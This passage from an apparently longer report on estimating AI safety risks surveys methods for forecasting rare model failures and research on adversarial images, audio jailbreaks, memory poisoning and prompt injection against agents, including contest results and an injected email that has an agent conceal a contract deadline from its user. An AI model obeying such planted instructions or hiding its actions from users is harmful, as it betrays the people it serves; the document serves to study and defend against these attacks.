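where the constants $C$ and $b$ come from the ten riskiest prompts.

Suppose, for example, that the riskiest prompt in 100 fails about once in 22,000 tries, and the riskiest in 1,000 about once in 150. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are about $-10$ and $-5$, so the curve halves the logarithm with every tenfold increase in prompts. It predicts that the riskiest prompt in 10,000 will fail about 8% of the time ($e^{-2.5}$) and the riskiest in 100,000 about 29% of the time ($e^{-1.25}$). A test of 1,000 prompts, with one answer to each, would probably have found no failures.

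When the researchers forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. But across all the sizes they tried, including tests of only 100 prompts, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, which implies that the other 28% missed by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler curve fitted to all the prompts instead of just the riskiest. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they could lead a developer to release a model that isn't ready.

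In most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues took the shortcut of calculating the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, although it could give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, they sampled 100 to 500 complete answers to each prompt and checked them for a key term. Their predictions of whether the riskiest prompt would fail more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases.

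Sampling enough answers is expensive when failures are rare. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes a cheaper way, called importance sampling. The researchers alter the model's activations to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers much more often. They sample $k$ answers $y_i$ from this version and correct for having used it:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P_{\text{original}}(y_i)}{P_{\text{unsafe}}(y_i)}\,h(y_i)$$

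Here $h(y_i)$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 were enough to measure a probability of about one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial systems.

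### Probabilities too small to sample

Both of those methods sample answers to given prompts. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) study the harder problem of estimating how often a model will produce a particular output across a distribution of inputs, even when that output is too rare to appear in a sample of practical size.

The experiments used three tiny language models with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random strings from eight distributions, such as strings of English words or fragments of computer code. The "behaviour" was predicting a chosen token next. The researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, and chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could then use roughly 65,000 inputs, a number at which ordinary sampling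 would nearly always find no cases.

Two of the methods use importance sampling on the inputs. They search for strings that make the chosen token more likely, then correct for how rare those strings are. Two others extrapolate from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, so they don't need to find any string that produces the token. The table gives the typical factor by which each method was wrong, converted from the squared errors that Wu and Hilton report.

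| Method | One-layer model | Four-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 12.7 | 14.0 |
| Fit a bell curve to the token's score | 11.1 | 12.4 |
| Split and recombine the activations | 7.1 | 9.3 |
| Search, treating each position in the string separately | 4.4 | 7.5 |
| Search, changing one token at a time in a whole string | 6.1 | 5.3 |

A fivefold error is good for a probability near one in a billion. But the researchers adjusted each method's raw estimates using the known probabilities of other tokens, and nobody would have such probabilities for real catastrophes. The models were also far smaller than any commercial chatbot, and predicting one token is much simpler than helping with a cyberattack.

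The search methods performed best, but they have the same weakness as red teaming. If the search never finds an input that triggers the behaviour, the estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton are more interested in extrapolation for this reason. Their best extrapolation method splits the model's activations on each input into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and pairs every first part with every second part. About 65,000 inputs then yield 4.3 billion artificial combinations, some of which may produce an output that none of the real inputs did. But the parts aren't truly independent, and the method stopped improving with more inputs before it matched the search methods.

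A newer method works on commercial models without access to their internals. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, reach rare events in stages. They sample prompts, keep those that cause the most severe behaviour, generate variations on them and repeat. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, four stages reach behaviour that one prompt in 10,000 would cause, because

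$$0.1\times0.1\times0.1\times0.1=0.0001$$

The method could produce an estimate from as few as 200 prompts, and it worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The behaviour tested on those two models was writing extremely long answers, which wastes computing power but isn't otherwise dangerous. The prompts came from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, and the estimates changed substantially depending on which model supplied the vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the estimates as failure rates in real use.

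### When users change what they ask

After a new model comes out, the messages people send change as they learn what it can do, give it harder tasks and share tricks that worked. Suppose a model fails once in a million messages. If a jailbreak that works half the time then spreads to one message in 100,000, the failure rate rises to about six in a million, even though the model hasn't changed.

Deployment simulation would miss this rise because the old conversations don't contain the jailbreak. In the GPT-5.4 study, changes in what users wrote caused less error than faults in the simulator. But GPT-5.4 was a modest step from GPT-5.2, and Williams and colleagues don't claim that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. A single model's failure rates also varied from week to week, typically by more than they changed between models. Updates to the models' standing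 instructions may explain part of this variation. The researchers suggest sampling only the most recent conversations.

Jones and colleagues would also miss it in their forecasts, because they assume that later messages come from the same distribution as the test messages. The forecasts in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* have the same limit, because the researchers tested on part of one collection of paraphrased requests and predicted the results for the rest.

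Estimating very small probabilities offers some protection against change. Suppose that no input becomes more than $K$ times as common as it was in the distribution used for the estimate. The new average risk then can't exceed $K$ times the old one:

$$R_{\text{new}}=\sum_x D_{\text{new}}(x)\,h(x)\;\le\;K\sum_x D_{\text{old}}(x)\,h(x)=K\,R_{\text{old}}$$

To guarantee a risk below one in 1,000 after a millionfold shift, a developer would have to show that the old risk was below one in a billion, the lowest probability in the range Wu and Hilton tested. They mention this use and propose a distribution wide enough to give some probability to any input a model might receive after release.

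An attacker who can write anything defeats the guarantee. There are about $10^{90}$ possible strings of 20 tokens, so even a uniform distribution would give each one a probability of only about $10^{-90}$. An attacker who always sends the same string makes it $10^{90}$ times as common, and no existing method can show that a risk is small enough to stay small when multiplied by $10^{90}$. If the old distribution gives an input zero probability, as with a type of file that the old model couldn't open, $K$ has no upper limit and the guarantee no longer applies.

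A developer can instead keep updating the forecast after release. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the riskiest messages in live traffic and using them to predict how much longer the model can run before a serious failure becomes likely. This would catch gradual changes in how people use the model, but it could detect a new attack only after someone had tried it.

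## What changes with images, sound and tool-using agents?

A model that accepts pictures or speech gives attackers more kinds of input to manipulate than a text-only model does. An agent that reads web pages and email also takes in material from strangers, some of whom may want to redirect it.

### Why pixels are easier to search than words

A multimodal model usually passes a picture through an image encoder, which turns it into numbers that the language model processes alongside the text. An attacker with access to the model's internals can calculate how a slight change to each pixel would affect the probability of a chosen harmful answer. If the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, a small change $\delta$ to the picture alters it by about

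$$\Delta\mathcal{L}\approx\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

where $g_i$ is the slope of the loss for the $i$-th pixel value. If no value may move by more than $\epsilon$, the best choice is to move every value by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction lowers the loss. The loss then falls by $\epsilon\sum_i|g_i|$.

A colour picture 224 pixels square has 150,528 values. Suppose the average slope is 0.001 and $\epsilon$ is 16/255, about 6% of the brightness range. The loss would then fall by about 9.4, making the harmful answer about 12,000 times as likely. In practice the slopes change as the image changes, so the attacker takes many small steps and recalculates the slopes after each one, as in the inner search of adversarial training.

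Text can be changed only by swapping whole tokens, and gradients are a poor guide to the effect of a swap. Images also offer far more possible inputs. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) compared an image with a text of 32 tokens, because the image takes up 32 tokens in one model. There are $10^{128}$ such texts with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and about $10^{362{,}507}$ such images.

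### The first attacks on chatbots that see

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) found that images worked far better than text for making open models produce abusive language. The better of two text attacks succeeded at most 8% of the time against Vicuna, a chatbot trained to avoid such language, even with 30 added tokens. Altered images succeeded every time against all the multimodal models the researchers tested.

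The text results could have meant that Vicuna was robust or that the attacks were weak. To find out, Carlini and colleagues used brute force to find inputs that made an older model, GPT-2, produce an unlikely word, then ran the attacks on the same problems. Every problem had a solution, but the better attack found one only 11% of the time, and 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens. They concluded that the attacks were too weak to test the models, and conjectured that better text attacks would succeed. Gradient search for text confirmed this later that year.

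Qi, Henderson and colleagues found that one picture could undo a model's refusals on many subjects. They adjusted the picture to make the open model MiniGPT-4 more likely to write 66 derogatory sentences, then showed it to the model with 40 harmful requests. For comparison, they also searched for a text with as many tokens as the picture. That search took about 12 times as much computation. The table gives the share of answers that were harmful.

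| Type of request | Ordinary picture | Adversarial picture | Adversarial text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on a group's identity | 26.2% | 78.5% | 58.5% |
| Disinformation | 48.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| Violence and crime | 50.1% | 84.0% | 24.0% |
| Hostility to humanity | 20.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |

MiniGPT-4 was easy to misuse even with an ordinary picture, so these rates are weak evidence about better-defended models. More importantly, the adversarial picture also worked for requests about violence, which the 66 sentences didn't cover. The researchers largely removed the effect by adding noise to the picture and having an image generator clean it up, but they warned that an attacker who knew about this defence might get round it.

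### Do adversarial pictures work on other models?

An attacker who can't see a commercial model's internals has to prepare an image on open models and hope it transfers, meaning it also works on the target. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues tested this on more than 40 open models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024). Their images jailbroke every model they were made for and almost no others. Preparing one image on eight models at once didn't improve transfer, even though the image jailbroke all eight.

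Attack images transferred only between nearly identical models. On three models that differed from the attacked one only in having some extra training data, the images raised the harmfulness score of answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model. An image made for one model also lost most of its effect after that model had trained for longer. But an image made by attacking eight very similar models together worked almost perfectly on a ninth. An attacker with several models closely related to a commercial one could therefore still be dangerous.

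Transfer between models had improved by 2026 but remained unreliable. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) used one open model to create a single attack image. They moved, rotated and resized the image while optimizing it so that the attack wouldn't depend on exact pixels, and they rewarded answers with the right meaning instead of one exact wording. On three small commercial models, the rate of harmful answers rose from 20% without an attack to 32% with it. Part of this increase may have come from the accompanying text, which told the model how to begin its answer. On one open model, that text alone raised the success rate from 21% to 91%.

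*Seeing No Evil* (2026) reports that attack images made on an open model had average success rates of 17% on GPT-4o, 30% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 35% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. An older method had rates of 6% to 12%. All three target models are several generations old.

Attackers do much better when they only want a model to misperceive a picture. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) includes a photograph of a panda that chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic described as a dog. Jia, Qin and colleagues tested such attacks on 1,000 photographs in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026). For each photograph, they chose a second picture and altered the photograph until five open models represented the two similarly, without changing any pixel value by more than 16/255. They also varied the brightness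 and colour balance while searching for each alteration.

In August 2026 they showed the altered photographs to five recent commercial models and asked for a short description. An attack counted as a success if another model judged that the description had the same main subject as a description of the second picture. On average, 66.7% of attacks succeeded, ranging from 55.7% on GPT-5.6 Luna to 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had withstood all of FAR.AI's prepared jailbreaks, failed on 61.4% of them.

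The difference probably arises because image encoders learn to recognise many of the same things, so if several of them represent a picture as a dog, another may too. A jailbreak also has to overcome refusal training, which varies more between developers. Refusal training doesn't teach a model to recognise images correctly, so a model can resist jailbreaks and still mistake a panda for a dog.

Jia and colleagues tried cleaning up the altered pictures with compression, blurring and other standard treatments, but this helped only a little. The average attack success rate on six slightly older commercial models fell from 85.5% to 68.8%. The study tested only the models' descriptions of the pictures, so it isn't clear how often an altered picture would lead an agent to take a harmful action.

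### Attacks through sound

Recorded speech is also a long list of numbers that an attacker can change slightly. But an attacker doesn't need gradients, because the same request can be spoken in many voices. In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026) turned 100 harmful requests into speech and tried them on ten open models. They repeated the test with VoiceShield, a filter on incoming audio, and with written safety instructions for the model. The last row gives the share of 100 harmless requests that the models refused.

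| Attack | No defence | Audio filter | Safety instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain spoken request | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Jailbreak prompt read aloud | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Request wrapped in a story | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Request hidden in harmless speech | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| Recording distorted in several ways | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
| Request spoken in several voices | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
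| Harmless requests refused | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

The strongest attack varied the speaker's language, accent, emotion, age, sex and speed. The attack counted as successful if any version worked, so part of its advantage comes from more attempts. The filter hardly affected it. The safety instructions stopped most attacks but made the models refuse nearly half of the harmless requests, the same trade-off as in text.

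Commercial systems can also be vulnerable to attacks that use sound. *Now You Hear Me* (2026) reports that changing the delivery style raised one attack's success rate on GPT-4o Realtime, an older voice model, from 87% to 96%.

*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) describes instructions hidden in audio so that a listener wouldn't notice them. The researchers prepared the audio on open models and used it against voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral. The attack transferred when the agent ran a version of the same model. When the agent had the same audio encoder but a different language model, getting it to produce a particular web link was much harder. This resembles the results for jailbreak images, where transfer also depended on how similar the models were.

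### Harmless prompts and unsafe pictures

Image generators can produce unsafe images from prompts that contain nothing objectionable. *DataPerf* (2022) gives the example of a prompt for a horse lying in ketchup, which can produce an image that looks like a dead horse in blood. A filter that checks only the prompt is unlikely to block this request.

Adversarial Nibbler was a public competition to collect such prompts, which *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024) calls "implicitly adversarial". Participants typed prompts into image generators until they got a picture they considered unsafe. They recorded how the prompt worked, rewrote it to describe what the picture showed, and noted the type of harm and any group it targeted. According to *From Seed to Harvest* (2025), they submitted 6,105 prompts over four rounds, of which 3,748 were unique. The failures involved violence, sexual content, hate and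 bias, with about eight times as many sexual prompts as hateful ones.

These cases fit both framings because the same prompt can come from an attacker or from someone who wants what it literally describes. A troll can ask for ketchup to get a gory picture past a filter, while a parent may want a silly picture for a child. In another example from *DataPerf*, a prompt for a Muslim man holding an object produces a picture of him with a gun, which can cause harm even when nobody is attacking the model.

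Fixing such a failure can therefore lower both worst-case and average risk. To measure how much average risk would fall, a developer would need to sample ordinary prompts and inspect the pictures as well as the text.

### An attacker in an ordinary session

When an attacker hides a prompt injection in a user's email, the user's request is harmless and the session is part of ordinary use, but the attacker has chosen some of the input.

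If a share $q$ of the items an agent reads contain an injection, and each injection works with probability $s$, the chance of at least one success in $m$ items is

$$1-(1-qs)^m$$

when the items are independent. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 items a day, one in 1,000 contains an injection, and 0.5% of injections work. The chance of a successful attack is about 0.5% a day, or 84% over a year. If half of the injections work, it is 39% a day.

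A developer needs both framings to estimate the risk of prompt injection. Sampling ordinary traffic can show how common injections are, but the developer has to attack the agent to estimate how often they could work. Both numbers will change, because attackers can improve their instructions and post them in more places.

Agents also give an attack more ways to spread. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a document can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and affect an unrelated session weeks later. In one experiment cited in the survey, attackers planted false memories 98.2% of the time just by sending queries. Malicious instructions can also sit in a tool's description, or pass from one agent to another that trusts it. None of the benchmarks in the survey, which runs to April 2026, tests attacks that persist across sessions.

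### What the contests found

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long public contest that Gray Swan ran with AISI's support in spring 2025. Participants tried to make agents break their rules, for example by revealing another patient's medical records. They could attack as the user or plant instructions in material the agent read. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second contest, which allowed only planted instructions. For an attack to succeed, the agent usually also had to hide what it had done from the user.

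| | 2025 contest | Contest reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Nearly 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | About 3.4% | About 3.2% |

The second contest had newer models and a harder goal, so agents may have improved despite the similar rates. In the first contest, participants succeeded against every model in every scenario. Planted instructions worked in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%. The gap was wider for forbidden actions, such as an illegal purchase, at 36.8% and 4.2%. These rates are higher than the one in the table because a session can contain many attempts. Participants chose their own methods and the scenarios differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planting the instructions.

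In the second contest, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants found at least one successful attack on Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios and on Gemini in all 37. In one scenario, an email contained instructions for the agent to mark a message about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary, so the user would see an ordinary summary and miss the deadline.

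A success rate of 0.5% counts every failed draft, but a real attacker can reuse the attacks that worked. Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, and at least half worked again. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus worked on 44% to 81% of tries against the other models, depending on the model. None of the selected attacks that had succeeded against the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. Unlike jailbreak images, text injections transferred well between models, especially from strong models to weaker ones.

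Attackers in the contest could see the conversation before the agent reached their text, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. A stranger writing an email would have to guess both. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, though a larger or more skilled group of attackers might have done better.

The newest evidence is less detailed, because the success rates from Gray Swan's contest of November 2026 don't separate prompt injection from other attacks. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the company also ran a contest devoted to prompt injection that autumn, with $300,000 in prizes. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that in 2024 clever participants could usually jailbreak even the best-defended models within about a day. Models have since become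 much more robust, and attacking agents takes more technical skill, so fewer people are able and willing to do it. A low success rate in a recent contest may therefore partly reflect a shortage of skilled attackers.

### Training a browser agent against its attacker

OpenAI described one way to keep looking for injections in December 2025, when it updated the agent in its web browser, ChatGPT Atlas. The company uses reinforcement learning to train a language model as the attacker, in a loop:

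1. The attacker writes an injection, such as an email or a web page.
2. A simulator runs the browser agent on it and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker uses this record to revise the injection and tries again.
4. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent on the attacks that succeeded and improves the safeguards around it.
5. The attacker starts again on the new version.

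OpenAI's attacker sees the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't, so OpenAI may find weaknesses before outsiders do. In one example, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent followed instructions in a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. After the update, the agent recognised the email as a prompt injection and warned the user.

The loop can fix only the failures its attacker finds, and repairing one example doesn't show how often the new agent fails. Nasr and colleagues had already shown that adaptive attacks could defeat most of the injection defences they tested. OpenAI itself compared prompt injection to scams and said it was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

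### Limiting what an agent can do

A developer can instead assume that some injections will work and restrict what they can achieve. An assistant that has no way to send email can't forward a password to a stranger, whatever it reads. If $P$ is the set of actions that the surrounding software permits, and the software enforces the limit correctly, then

$$\text{harm from any one action}\;\le\;\max_{a\in P}\,\text{harm}(a)$$

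This limit holds for every possible input, including attacks that nobody has thought of. Unlike a red team's result, it doesn't depend on how hard anyone searched. Most of the layered safeguards around chatbots, by contrast, have to recognise an attack to stop it.

Removing tools would make many agents useless, so some designs restrict how an agent can use them. In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, one model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model reads the emails or web pages and extracts what the plan needs, such as an address, but can't use any tools. Ordinary software runs the plan, tracks where each piece of information came from, and uses that record to check every action against a set of rules before carrying it out. It might block an attempt to send a private document to an address that came from a stranger's email.

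CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, the office-work benchmark that Nasr and colleagues also used, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. The loss is modest, but it falls mostly on tasks where the agent can't plan until it has read something. For example, a user who says "do what my landlord asks in this email" wants the agent to take instructions from the email, which the design prevents. Someone also has to write the rules, and rules that are too strict will block legitimate work.

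Such limits don't prevent every kind of harm. A malicious email can still make the second model give a false summary, which the user may act on. An attacker can also misuse an action that the task requires. An assistant that sorts email needs permission to mark messages as read, which was all the attacker needed in the case of the contract deadline. The developer could require the user's approval for each such change, but a user who has to approve hundreds a day would save little time and might stop checking them.
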